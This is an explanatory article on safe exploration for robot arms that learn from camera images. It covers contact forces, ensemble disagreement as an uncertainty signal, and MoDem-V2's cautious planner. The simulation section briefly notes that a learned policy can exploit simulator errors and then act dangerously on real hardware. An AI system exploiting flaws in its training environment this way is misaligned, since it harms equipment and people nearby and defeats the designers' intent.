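# Safe exploration for robots that learn from camera images: ensembles, uncertainty and contact force

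## Why can a robot that learns from camera images do damage?

Safe exploration means trying new actions while keeping the harm done during learning within limits. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A failed trial does no damage in a simulator, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an uncontrolled motion on a physical robot can break the hardware or hit something nearby.

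In one task from *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023), a Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints, learns to push a block up an incline to a fixed goal. Three cameras view the scene from the left, the right and above. The gripper has to rise as the block climbs and keep precise contact, or the block slips beneath it or around its side. If the gripper comes in slightly too low, it presses into the ramp.

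### The learning loop

Every 80 milliseconds the robot receives an observation, made up of camera images and proprioception (the arm's readings of its own joints). A function called the policy turns the observation into an action, which in this task is a target position for the gripper. The arm moves, the robot receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and the loop starts again. One attempt from start to reset is an episode. On the incline, gravity resets the task by pulling the block back down once the arm withdraws.

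The robot tries to learn a policy that maximizes the total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less. Lancaster and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Their reward is sparse. Software gives +1 for each time step at which it detects the green block covering the red goal area, and nothing otherwise. This reward is easy to compute from camera images, but the signal carries little information, since the robot earns zero both when its gripper stops short of the block and when it grinds into the ramp.

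Because reward arrives late, the learner also trains a critic (or value function), which estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. Each update moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Over many updates, high estimates spread backwards from the goal to the moves that led there.

Model-free methods learn a policy, a critic or both directly from experience, without predicting how the scene will change. Model-based methods add a world model, which *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system that predicts how task-relevant parts of the world will change. In manipulation, this means predicting how they will change when the robot acts. By this definition, a critic alone is not a world model, because it summarises how useful an action is without predicting what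 the action changes.

The system on the incline has five learned parts. An encoder compresses the observation into a latent state, a list of 50 numbers. A dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. A reward predictor, a critic and a policy all take these 50 numbers as input. The system doesn't convert the latent state back into an image, and no one assigns meanings to its entries, so no entry has to correspond to the block's position or the force on the gripper.

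Model predictive control (MPC) turns these predictions into motion. The planner generates 510 candidate sequences of five actions, each covering 0.4 seconds, and runs them through the dynamics model. The score of a sequence is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵Q,

where the r terms are predicted rewards and Q is the critic's estimate of everything after the fifth step. The planner combines the high-scoring candidates, executes only the first action, and plans again from the next images.

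Planning of this kind can save physical practice, since an imagined push uses computation but causes no wear. The relevant measure is sample efficiency, the task performance a learner gains per step, episode or hour of interaction with the world. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) states that most reinforcement-learning algorithms need millions of interactions. At 80 milliseconds each, one million steps take about 22 hours of uninterrupted motion.

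Demonstrations shorten the search. In behaviour cloning (BC), a policy learns to copy a demonstrator's actions, and Lancaster and colleagues start from ten demonstrations, which a person gave by steering the arm with a virtual-reality headset. Model-free learners gain from demonstrations too, so the figure of millions does not always hold. In eight minutes, Liu and colleagues trained an arm to insert a USB plug using camera images, joint readings and force readings. It then succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts, though the scene did not vary between them, which made the task easier. Their system needed one demonstration, and it limited exploration by allowing software to steer the gripper back when it strayed more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path.

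### Force, torque and hardware faults

Pushing a block is a contact-rich task. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for tasks that require sustained, changing contact, in which motion and force depend tightly on each other. Picking up a cup and setting it down doesn't qualify, because the grip stays fixed once it closes.

In their simulated experiments, Lancaster and colleagues count any force from the end of the arm above 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram object, as a safety violation. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots working beside people, allows 280 newtons on the back of a hand during the first half second of an impact and 140 newtons after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). Those limits concern people, and a delicate object may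 break well below them.

A force at the gripper also loads the joints. Torque, the turning effect at a joint, equals the force multiplied by its perpendicular distance from the joint's axis. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists torque limits for the Franka Research 3, a later model of the Panda, of 87 newton-metres for the four joints nearest the base and 12 for the three nearest the hand. A force of 100 newtons acting 12 centimetres from the axis of one of these wrist joints is enough to reach its limit, and the shoulder can still be far below its own limit at that point.

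How hard an impact is depends on speed, mass and stiffness. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the relation for a robot that strikes a person, and the same reasoning covers a ramp bolted to a table. Treat the surface as a spring of stiffness k. The moving arm has kinetic energy ½mv², where v is its speed and m its effective mass, the share of the arm's inertia that takes part in the collision. At the instant of greatest compression all of this energy sits in the spring, which then stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

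F = v√(mk).

The peak force doubles if the robot moves twice as fast or if the surface is four times as stiff. For example, if an effective mass of three kilograms moves at 0.4 metres per second into a surface that yields five millimetres under 100 newtons, the force peaks at just under 100 newtons. On a surface four times as stiff, it peaks at just under 200 newtons.

The formula ignores energy losses and any push from the motors during the impact, and the effective mass changes with the arm's pose, so measured forces vary. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second averaged 98 ± 44 newtons, though some of that spread may come from the measuring device, which is sensitive to where it is hit.

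After the impact the arm may keep pressing, and speed then no longer matters much. Zhang and colleagues explain that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces a large force, because the controller keeps pushing the arm towards a position it cannot reach. Compliant control reduces this force by letting the arm yield. On the incline the learner's actions are positions, so a target only a few centimetres too low can produce a large force. The delay between the policy's decisions adds to the danger. At the Panda's maximum hand speed of 1.7 metres per second, the gripper would travel almost 14 centimetres between one decision and the next.

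Robots of this type have built-in protection. Franka Robotics' control software aborts a motion when a command breaks a required limit, for example on joint speed or acceleration. ROS's *Struct Errors*, a documentation page for software that controls Franka arms, lists the errors that can follow, including a collision reflex, which triggers when torque passes a threshold during a motion, and separate flags for excessive joint speed, excessive power and a torque reading outside the safe range. These events are hardware faults, and on the real arm Lancaster and colleagues count a safety violation whenever a fault requires a person to step in. A fault may stop the arm before anything breaks, and some damage, such as a scratched ramp, may not trigger a fault. Even when nothing breaks, frequent faults disrupt training because someone has to clear each one.

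Fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque do not fully solve the problem. Lancaster and colleagues imposed such limits in all their experiments and still saw repeated faults with MoDem, the earlier system they built on. Limits tight enough to rule out every harmful push can also leave the arm too weak to move the block.

### What camera images leave out

The learner on the incline works from images, which is much harder than working from measurements of the block's position and the force on the gripper at every instant. For each camera, it receives two stacked colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 300,000 numbers, from which the encoder has to extract whatever bears on the task. Only the sparse reward and the learner's own prediction errors indicate which features matter.

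Force is harder to estimate from camera images than position. A picture taken a centimetre before contact looks much the same whether the gripper is about to touch the ramp gently or drive into it, and a single frame does not show speed. Images taken during contact are little better when both surfaces are stiff, because the deformation that would reveal the force is tiny. The gripper may also hide the point of contact from the camera. *Touch begins where vision ends* (2025) raises both the small deformations and the blocked view as problems. In experiments with a roller that slides along a surface, *TriPilot-FF* (2026) warns that excessive force can build up before it becomes obvious in the video.

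Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContactBench 1.0*, measured how often this leads to hard contact. They trained two camera-only policies on 100 human demonstrations per task, ran each policy 30 times on each of six tasks with a real arm, and counted the runs in which the peak force at the wrist exceeded 40 newtons. When plugging in a charger, one policy exceeded that force in 80% of runs and the other in 40%, although the benchmark's printed outlets need only 8 to 29 newtons. The arm kept pushing even when the pins had missed the holes. On an easier task, opening a door by its knob, the figures were 10% and 7%. Both policies copied demonstrations and did not explore by trial and error, which would have added to the risk.

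Adding touch sensors did not solve this problem. With tactile fingertips, the two policies exceeded 40 newtons in 83% and 40% of the charger runs. On the doorknob, the rates were 63% and 43%, worse than those of the camera-only versions. Part of the problem is that the sensors were on the inner fingertips, so they missed contact when the back of a gripper finger struck the object during nut threading.

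Images can sometimes reveal force. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) describes an estimator that infers force from images of a gripper whose soft fingers bend visibly under load. Training the estimator required readings from a real force sensor, and it can estimate force only once the fingers have begun to bend. A rigid gripper approaching a ramp doesn't bend visibly, so the robot has to predict the force to have any warning of it.

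### Why simulation does not remove the problem

One way to avoid damage is to let the robot make its mistakes in a simulator and then move the finished policy to the real robot. This often works for walking robots. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) attributes that success to the simulator having to model only the robot and a static ground, and describes transfer as far less reliable for contact-rich manipulation.

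Contact is especially hard to simulate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that real materials deform, that friction changes with sliding speed, and that a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To run quickly, simulators use simpler models, such as single contact points and idealised springs. A policy can learn to exploit the resulting errors and then behave dangerously on the real robot. Engineers try to prevent this by measuring the physical parameters more carefully, or by varying them at random during training so that the policy tolerates a range of values. *ConCent* (2026) reports that both methods often fail for contact-rich tasks.

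*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes force-controlled grasping with a robotic hand that moved from simulation to hardware without further training. Its policy received joint torques, contact forces and the object's position as inputs, which gave it far more information than an arm that learns from pixels has. Simulation can replace some of the practice on a real robot, but the robot still has to learn from real contact where the simulated contact physics is wrong.

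### The exploration dilemma

To predict what happens when the gripper touches the ramp, the learner on the real arm needs data from that contact. Until it has those data, it must choose its actions when its predictions about contact are at their worst.

The incline task shows how this leads to a fault. When planning begins, the world model and critic have been trained on ten demonstrations and 5,000 further steps, under seven minutes of motion, which the cloned policy collected with some random noise added. Nearly all of this data lies close to what the demonstrator did. The original MoDem's planner nevertheless drew candidates from the whole range of possible actions, so most of their scores were extrapolations, some too low and some too high. Picking the highest score tends to select an overestimate, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a bad action with a high score.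 Successive choices could also lie far apart, which made the arm lurch from one target to the next. Lancaster and colleagues report that on the real robot, MoDem triggered a safety fault within its first two exploration episodes by pressing too hard on the incline.

Staying close to the demonstrations would avoid most of this damage, but the robot would learn little beyond them. Penalising torque through the reward comes too late for the first episodes, because the robot has to exert the torque before it receives the penalty. The planner needs a sign, before the arm moves, that a score is a guess. Several models trained to make the same prediction can provide one, because their predictions tend to diverge where data are scarce.

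## How does an ensemble show what a robot does not know?

An ensemble is a group of models trained to predict the same thing, and its disagreement is the spread of their predictions for one input. How reliable this spread is as a warning depends on what makes the models differ and what they predict.

### How members come to differ

Five copies of a network that start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order make the same predictions, so their agreement is no evidence that the predictions are reliable. The copies need some random difference, usually in their starting weights. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the predictions fit the data. Many sets of weights fit a limited data set about equally well, and the set a network reaches depends on its starting weights and the order of the examples.

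Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, explain why disagreement between an ensemble's members is a useful signal. The members' predictions agree where the robot has plenty of data, because they all have to fit the same outcomes. Where data are scarce, little constrains the weights, so each prediction depends heavily on chance. According to *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), the agreement should extend to situations that resemble familiar ones, because networks generalise. A robot with cameras relies on this, since it almost never receives exactly the same image twice.

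Bootstrapping also gives each member its own version of the data. It draws N examples at random from the N recorded, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others never. The chance that an example never appears is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so each member gets about 63% of the distinct examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) found that bootstrapping made performance worse, and that random starting weights and shuffled examples gave enough variety. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) also found random starting weights sufficient, for critics that play video games. If a robot has only ten demonstrations to start from, withholding over a third of the data from each member is a serious drawback.

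Dropout produces a spread of predictions from a single network by switching off a random selection of its internal units. Engineers normally do this only during training. If they leave dropout on afterwards and run the same input through the network many times, each pass gives a slightly different prediction. This takes little computation, but Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) that dropout underestimates uncertainty. Osband and colleagues could not get useful estimates from it on a simple curve-fitting problem.

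Kahn and colleagues combined dropout with bootstrapping for a small drone and a model car that learn to avoid obstacles from camera images. They used 50 bootstrapped networks in simulation but only five on the real vehicles, where predictions had to be ready in time for the next decision. They caution that so few networks often give inaccurate estimates. Five is still a common choice, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend it as the default. With five random draws from a bell curve, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about a third, so disagreement among five networks is a rough measure of uncertainty even without other sources of error.

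### Mean and standard deviation

For M members with predictions x₁ to x_M, the mean and standard deviation are

μ = (x₁ + … + x_M)/M

σ = √[((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_M − μ)²)/M].

Suppose five critics score two possible pushes on the incline. For a slow push close to the demonstrations, they output 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2. The mean is 6.0, the squared differences from it average 0.02, and the standard deviation is about 0.14. For a fast push unlike the demonstrations, they output 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10. The mean is 7.0, the squared differences average 6.8, and the standard deviation is about 2.6.

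A planner that compares only the means picks the fast push. A planner with a single critic would pick the fast push if that critic were one of the three that score it highly, and the slow push otherwise. In either case, the score alone doesn't show that the choice depends on chance.

### Lack of data and noise

A robot's predictions can be uncertain because it lacks data. More experience can reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or from information that the sensors do not supply, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it. For example, the block on the incline may slip differently on two identical pushes. Camera images also reveal little about force, so even a perfect model of the images could not narrow its prediction to one outcome.

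To measure both kinds, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each network output a mean μ and a variance σ². For an observed outcome y, training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/2σ²,

plus a constant. A small variance makes any error in the second term expensive, and a large variance increases the first term, so the network learns how widely outcomes scatter around its predictions. It learns this only at inputs that resemble its data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values elsewhere. A single network could therefore output a tiny variance for a push that the robot has never tried.

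An ensemble of these networks has two kinds of spread, and they add up:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic part. In this invented example, five members predict the contact force of two pushes, with means in newtons and variances in newtons squared.

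| | Familiar push: mean | Familiar push: variance | New push: mean | New push: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 18 | 75 | 8 | 8 |
| Member 2 | 22 | 83 | 32 | 10 |
| Member 3 | 20 | 79 | 20 | 9 |
| Member 4 | 21 | 77 | 14 | 7 |
| Member 5 | 19 | 81 | 26 | 11 |
| Average | 20 | 79 | 20 | 9 |

For the familiar push, the variance of the means is 2, so the total is 79 + 2 = 81. For the new push, the variance of the means is 72, so the total is 9 + 72 = 81. Both pushes have an expected force of 20 newtons and a standard deviation of 9 newtons, but practice would reduce the uncertainty only for the new one.

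Chua and colleagues want to keep the two parts separate so that an exploring robot does not keep repeating a noisy action it can learn nothing from. The distinction also matters for caution, because a robot that treats all variance as a sign of unfamiliarity would avoid the familiar push no matter how often it had practised it.

A safety check, however, must also account for the aleatoric part. If the combined predictions follow a bell curve, each push has about a 13% chance of exceeding 30 newtons. The spread of the means is 1.4 newtons for the familiar push and 8.5 for the new one, so a warning based only on that spread would probably let the familiar push through. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own safety system for a robot arm, which responds only to epistemic uncertainty.

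A common shortcut is to train ensemble members that each output a single value and to treat the spread of those values as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and found that it worked less well than also training the members to predict the variance. With few data, each member also fits some of the noise, so the spread is not purely epistemic. Seo and colleagues object to the shortcut for that reason and use the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which compares the members' whole predicted distributions.

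### What the members can disagree about

An ensemble can predict any quantity that a planner uses, such as the next latent state, which is a list of numbers. *InDRiVE* (2025), a method for training driving agents, computes the variance across members for each of 1,024 latent entries and averages the results. This average requires no reward, so it is available from the start, but it can hide disagreement confined to a few entries. If members disagree about one entry out of 50 and agree about the rest, the average is one-fiftieth of that entry's variance.

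Members can also predict the reward or the critic's value. In the ensemble used by Seyde and colleagues, each of the five members has its own dynamics model, reward model and critic, and disagreement is measured over the total future reward. They argue that a robot should not spend time on uncertainty that is irrelevant to its task. On simulated control tasks with camera images, a version that sought out disagreement about the next latent state scored 35% lower on average than their full method.

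That ranking measures learning speed and may not carry over to safety. If the reward depends only on whether the block covers the goal, total future reward is a poor measure of force. Five critics could all predict a high score for a hard push while the dynamics models make different predictions about what happens when the gripper meets the ramp. Disagreement between critics is a sign of harm only to the extent that harm affects the reward or happens in the same unfamiliar situations as the disagreement.

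A more direct approach is to predict the harmful event itself. Kahn and colleagues train their networks to output the probability of a collision from a camera image and a planned sequence of moves. Each network's last step converts a raw score y into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−y)). They measure the spread of the raw scores because the conversion shrinks differences near 0 and 1. For example, raw scores of −9 and −3 become probabilities of about 0.01% and 4.7%, which both look fairly safe although the scores are far apart. The robot has to collide gently or receive recorded crashes before the prediction is useful.

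### Why disagreement is usually measured in latent space

A robot with cameras can compare latent predictions without generating images. The latent state is also far smaller than an image, much of which shows the table and the background. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses an ensemble of small networks that each predict one step ahead in latent space, and reports that they add little computation.

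The members' predictions can be compared only if all members use the same latent space. No one assigns meanings to the entries, so the tenth number from one encoder need not correspond to the tenth number from another. Two members with separate encoders could differ on every entry while predicting the same outcome. The five members in Seyde and colleagues' system share one encoder for this reason.

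Seo and colleagues train a single world model, freeze it, and then train an ensemble of five small networks to predict its next latent state. If the encoder trained alongside the ensemble, the networks' target would keep changing. *InDRiVE* also keeps ensemble training from altering the world model, so that disagreement reflects missing data and not changes to the latent space. However, a separate ensemble may not capture the true uncertainty of the world model, whose predictions the planner relies on.

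Sharing an encoder also removes a source of disagreement. Osband and colleagues describe lower diversity between members as the drawback of sharing the image-processing network. Suppose someone fixes a thin bar across the ramp, and the encoder, whose training never required it to detect such a bar, outputs the latent state of an empty ramp. Every member then receives a familiar input and may predict that a push is safe. Adding members does not help, because the encoder's output contains no information about the bar.

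Seo and colleagues report that world models often turn unfamiliar scenes into familiar-looking latent states in this way. They therefore measure the ensemble's disagreement for a latent state together with the proposed action. This can detect an unusual action proposed in an ordinary-looking state, but it cannot recover a bar that the encoder has left out of the latent state.

### From value networks to PETS

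Osband and colleagues used an ensemble to decide what a learner should try. Their system plays Atari video games with ten critics on top of one image network. For each episode, it picks one critic at random and follows that critic's estimates throughout. If the critic overrates an untried move, the system makes the move and the result corrects the estimate. Across 49 games, the system reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than the standard method, which explores by making occasional random moves. Trying an overrated move does no harm in a video game, but on the incline it led MoDem's planner to press the gripper into the ramp.

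Later in 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, the networks described above that output a mean and a variance, for prediction tasks that didn't involve robots. Chua and colleagues then built them into a planner called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling).

PETS begins with one trial of random actions, trains five bootstrapped networks on the result, and retrains them after each further trial. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a distribution over the next state. PETS plans by model predictive control and tests each candidate action sequence with 20 imagined runs, called particles. For each particle, it samples the next state from one network's predicted distribution, feeds that state back in with the next action, and repeats until the sequence ends. It scores each sequence by the average reward over all particles. In one variant,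 each particle uses a single network for the whole run. The variance among particles from one network reflects noise, and the differences between the networks' averages reflect lack of data.

On a simulated running task called half-cheetah, PETS needed one eighth as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as many as Proximal Policy Optimization, two model-free methods. All four test tasks were simulations with measured states, so the results do not show how PETS would perform with camera images. The gain came from more than disagreement among the networks. In a comparison of model types, a single network with a predicted variance did slightly better than an ensemble of single-value networks, and an ensemble of networks that each predicted a variance did best.

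PETS accounts for uncertainty but is not cautious, because it ranks plans by their average reward. Suppose one plan earns a reward of 10 in 16 of its 20 particles and 0 in the other four, because one of the five networks predicts that the arm will jam. Its average is 8, so it beats a plan that earns 7 in every particle. To avoid the jam, the planner has to penalize plans on which the networks disagree. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds a more cautious method on PETS.

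### Gaussian processes as an alternative

Before neural ensembles, many researchers who wanted uncertainty estimates chose a Gaussian process (GP). A GP predicts the outcome for a new input by using a formula called a kernel to measure how similar the input is to recorded examples. It outputs a mean and a variance without using random starting weights. With the usual kernels, the variance grows as the input gets farther from the recorded examples.

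GPs learn well from few examples. When Chua and colleagues tested a GP-based controller on balancing a pole on a moving cart, it slightly outperformed PETS. They could not run it on their three larger tasks, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the amount of data and the square of the number of state entries. Doubling the data requires eight times as much computation, and going from the four numbers that describe a cart and pole to the 50 in the incline's latent state would require about 156 times as much. A neural network's prediction time does not depend on how many examples it trained on.

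A GP has the advantage that its variance follows mathematically from stated assumptions about smoothness and noise. If the real system satisfies suitable assumptions, engineers can prove error bounds that hold with a chosen probability, and a controller can then reject any action whose bound crosses a safety limit. Contact fits these assumptions poorly because force rises abruptly when a gripper meets a stiff ramp. Chua and colleagues note that common kernels are ill-suited to such jumps, so bounds that assume smoothness offer little protection there.

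Neural networks can represent abrupt changes more easily, but an ensemble of five has no comparable bound. Kahn and colleagues mention theoretical guarantees for bootstrapping but say that robots can rarely use enough bootstrapped networks for accurate estimates. An ensemble is the more practical choice for a robot that learns contact from images, but its uncertainty estimates have to be tested by experiment.

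### Attraction or avoidance

The same disagreement can draw a robot towards the unknown or keep it away. Seyde and colleagues express both options in one formula:

score = μ + βσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted total reward. A positive β adds a bonus for uncertainty, and a negative β turns it into a penalty.

In the earlier example, the slow push had a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the fast push had 7.0 and 2.6. With β = 1, the scores are about 6.1 and 9.6, so the planner picks the fast push. With β = −1, they are about 5.9 and 4.4, so it picks the slow one. The choice changes at a β of about −0.4, so a weaker penalty is not enough to make the robot choose the more cautious push.

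Seyde and colleagues tested optimistic exploration in simulation, starting β at zero and raising it by 0.001 per episode. On a version of the cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, their method scored 631 on average after 300,000 steps, against 192 with β fixed at zero, though results varied widely between runs. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, the bonus made no clear difference. In another test, a simulated disc had to leave an enclosure through a gap only slightly wider than itself, with no reward to guide it. The optimistic version escaped most often. The disc could hit the walls without harm, whereas a real arm exploring a narrow gap this way could damage itself.

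The penalty is the natural choice for safety, and MoDem-V2 uses it with an ensemble of actors and critics. Whether the penalty is added or subtracted depends on what the ensemble predicts. Kahn and colleagues predict danger, so they add the standard deviation to the collision score. If the raw scores have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 3, the mean alone gives a collision probability of about 0.25%. Adding two standard deviations raises the estimate to 50%.

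A bonus for disagreement tends to correct itself, because the robot visits the uncertain region and the data it collects there reduce the disagreement. A penalty can keep the robot away from a harmless push, because the robot collects no data on pushes it avoids and the members' predictions keep differing. Kahn and colleagues suggest that overly pessimistic estimates may explain why their cautious drone learned a suboptimal policy, and they propose combining caution with some optimistic exploration. On the incline, the robot has to try pushes slightly beyond its demonstrations, where the members' predictions still largely agree, and widen that range as new data arrive.

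## How can a planner use disagreement to choose cautious actions?

MoDem-V2, the system that learns to push the block up the incline, scores each plan by its expected return minus ten times the disagreement among five critics. To keep the robot close to its demonstrations, it also draws candidate plans from a learned policy and gives the planner control only gradually. All three measures modify the planner of MoDem, an earlier system that pressed too hard to be trained safely on a real arm.

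### How MoDem learns from demonstrations

Hansen, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested the earlier system, *MoDem*, on 21 simulated tasks with camera images, using five demonstrations per task. Lancaster and colleagues use ten. Training has three phases.

Behaviour cloning first trains the encoder and the policy together on the demonstrations alone. With so few examples, the cloned policy seldom succeeds by itself. Small errors lead the robot into scenes that the demonstrations don't cover, where its next actions are worse. Cloning has no measure of success that could be used to correct them.

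The seeding phase then collects the 5,000 noisy steps used to first train the world model and critic. Random motion would rarely move the block towards the goal, so it would provide little data about reward. On three tasks with a simulated hand, Hansen and colleagues found that seeding from the cloned policy greatly sped up learning compared with random motion.

The planner then takes control, and each new episode joins the training data. Ten demonstrations would soon be a tiny fraction of it, so MoDem oversamples them. They supply 75% of each training batch at first, and this share falls to 25% over 100,000 steps. For most tasks on the real arm, a batch holds 64 short snippets of motion, so the number from demonstrations falls from 48 to 16.

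This worked well in simulation. After 100,000 steps, MoDem succeeded in 53% of attempts at the hand tasks, while the methods Hansen and colleagues compared it with almost never succeeded. Lancaster and colleagues argue that using a real robot raises problems that the simulated study did not show.

### Why MoDem's planner presses too hard

At every decision, MoDem draws 512 candidate sequences of five actions. The policy supplies 5% of them, about 26. The others come from a bell curve for each action, which starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The planner scores all the candidates, refits the curves to the 64 best and draws again. It does this for four to eight rounds, depending on the task.

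A standard deviation of 2 is wide if each action coordinate runs from −1 to 1, a common scaling. About 62% of the values drawn for each coordinate would fall outside that range and be clipped to −1 or 1. Actions on the incline have three coordinates. If the demonstrated action were at the centre of the range, a draw would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing within 0.2 of it on all three. In most decisions, none of the 486 draws from the initial curve would land that close.

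Lancaster and colleagues attribute MoDem's violent motion to this wide search, because most candidates lie where the world model and critic have no data. The repeated rounds can make this worse, since each one moves the curve towards the best-scoring candidates, including those that score well only by mistake.

MoDem has a weak safeguard called clipped double Q-learning, a standard technique that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as a training target. If the two estimates are independent draws from the same bell curve, the lower one is on average only 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. Using the lower estimate offers little protection when both critics overrate the same push.

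### Drawing plans from the policy

MoDem-V2 draws candidate plans from its own policies instead of from the wide curve. It has five policies, called actors, each paired with a critic. To build a candidate, an actor proposes an action for the current latent state, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and these two steps repeat until the plan is complete. Added noise makes the candidates differ. If the actors contribute equally, each supplies 102 of the 510 candidates.

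The candidates therefore stay near actions that the robot has already tried, where the world model and critics have data. Consecutive targets also tend to lie close together, because each action depends on the state predicted just before it. This spacing affects force on a position-controlled arm, because the controller pushes less hard toward a target just ahead of the gripper than toward one deep inside the ramp.

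The actors can still move away from the demonstrations. Each one keeps training to maximise its critic's estimate, so the centre of the search shifts as data arrive. It can shift towards an action whose value the critic overestimates, so the planner needs another check on the scores.

MoDem-V2 also samples and scores its candidates only once per decision, so the planner has less opportunity to concentrate its search on candidates with overestimated scores.

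### Scoring a plan with five critics

A plan's return is still the sum of the discounted rewards predicted over five steps and a critic's discounted estimate, Q, of all later rewards. MoDem-V2 computes this estimate with each of its five critics, which gives five returns for the same plan.

A critic needs both a final latent state and a final action to produce Q. In MoDem-V2, a critic evaluates final actions only from actors that were not trained to maximise that critic's Q. For example, critic 1 can evaluate an action from actor 2 but not one from actor 1.

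This rule reduces overestimation. Actor 1 has learned to choose the actions that critic 1 rates highest, including those that critic 1 overrates. Suppose ten final actions are all worth exactly 6, and each critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If actor 1 picks the action that critic 1 rates highest, critic 1's estimate for it averages about 7.5. Critic 2's estimate for the same action averages 6, because critic 2's errors did not affect the choice. Real critics share an encoder and training data, so their errors are partly correlated and some overestimation remains.

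The planner then combines the five returns into a score:

score = w₁ × mean + w₂ × standard deviation,

with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −10. In this invented example, one plan follows the demonstrated path up the incline and the other takes an untried shortcut.

| | Demonstrated path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Five returns | 10, 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 | 14, 9, 13, 11, 13 |
| Mean | 10 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 1.79 |
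| Score | 8.6 | −5.9 |

The shortcut has the higher mean return, and four of the five critics predict a higher return for it than any critic predicts for the demonstrated path. With w₂ = −10, the planner still ranks the shortcut far lower. That is a severe penalty, since a w₂ of about −1.2 would give the two plans equal scores.

The penalty is large relative to the return the robot can earn. The robot earns at most 1 per step, so its return cannot exceed 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, and a standard deviation of 2 cancels all of that. If all five critics predict that a plan will earn nothing, the plan scores 0 and beats the shortcut. The planner can therefore choose a plan that is certain to fail over one that will probably succeed. Drawing candidates from the actors makes hopeless plans less common but does not exclude them.

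The right weight depends on the task. *TD-MPC2* (2023), which describes a related system trained on many tasks at once, applies a similar penalty and notes that users have to choose its weight by hand. It calls choosing the weight this way infeasible when estimated values differ drastically between tasks. Lancaster and colleagues could use −10 for all four of their tasks, which all give a sparse reward of 1 per successful step.

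### Turning scores into a motion

The planner does not simply execute the plan with the best score. It gives each candidate a weight of

weight = e^(0.5 × score)

and averages their actions using these weights. The factor of 0.5 is a setting called the temperature, and a higher value concentrates the weight on the best plans. At 0.5, every additional 1.4 points of score doubles a plan's weight. An extra 0.14 in standard deviation costs 1.4 points, so it halves the weight.

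In the example, the demonstrated path scores 14.5 points more than the shortcut and gets about 1,400 times its weight. Without the disagreement penalty, the planner would use only the means and give the shortcut 2.7 times the weight of the demonstrated path. If these are the only two candidates and the shortcut's first target is 20 millimetres lower, the weighted average of the two targets is about 0.01 millimetres below the demonstrated one with the penalty. Without the penalty, the average is almost 15 millimetres below it, which could be inside the ramp.

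The planner finally draws the action from a bell curve around this average. The curve's width is the weighted spread of the candidates' actions, which in the example is about 0.5 millimetres with the penalty and 9 millimetres without it. Penalising disagreement can therefore make the motion steadier as well as shift its target.

One weakness is that no critic has evaluated the averaged action. If half the weight is on plans that pass an obstacle on the left and half on plans that pass it on the right, the average may lead straight into the obstacle. Actors trained from the same few demonstrations are less likely to split this way, though the formula does not prevent it.

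### Handing over control gradually

Even a cautious planner can choose poor actions when its models are new. Several in a row can take the robot into scenes far from its data, where the planner's scores are even less reliable. Lancaster and colleagues therefore let the cloned policy make most of the early decisions.

At each decision, the planner has control with probability α, and otherwise the cloned policy does. α rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps, or 25,000 steps for the simulated incline task. When the cloned policy has control, the system draws noisy actions from it and weights them by a critic's estimate. This calculation does not look ahead or penalize disagreement.

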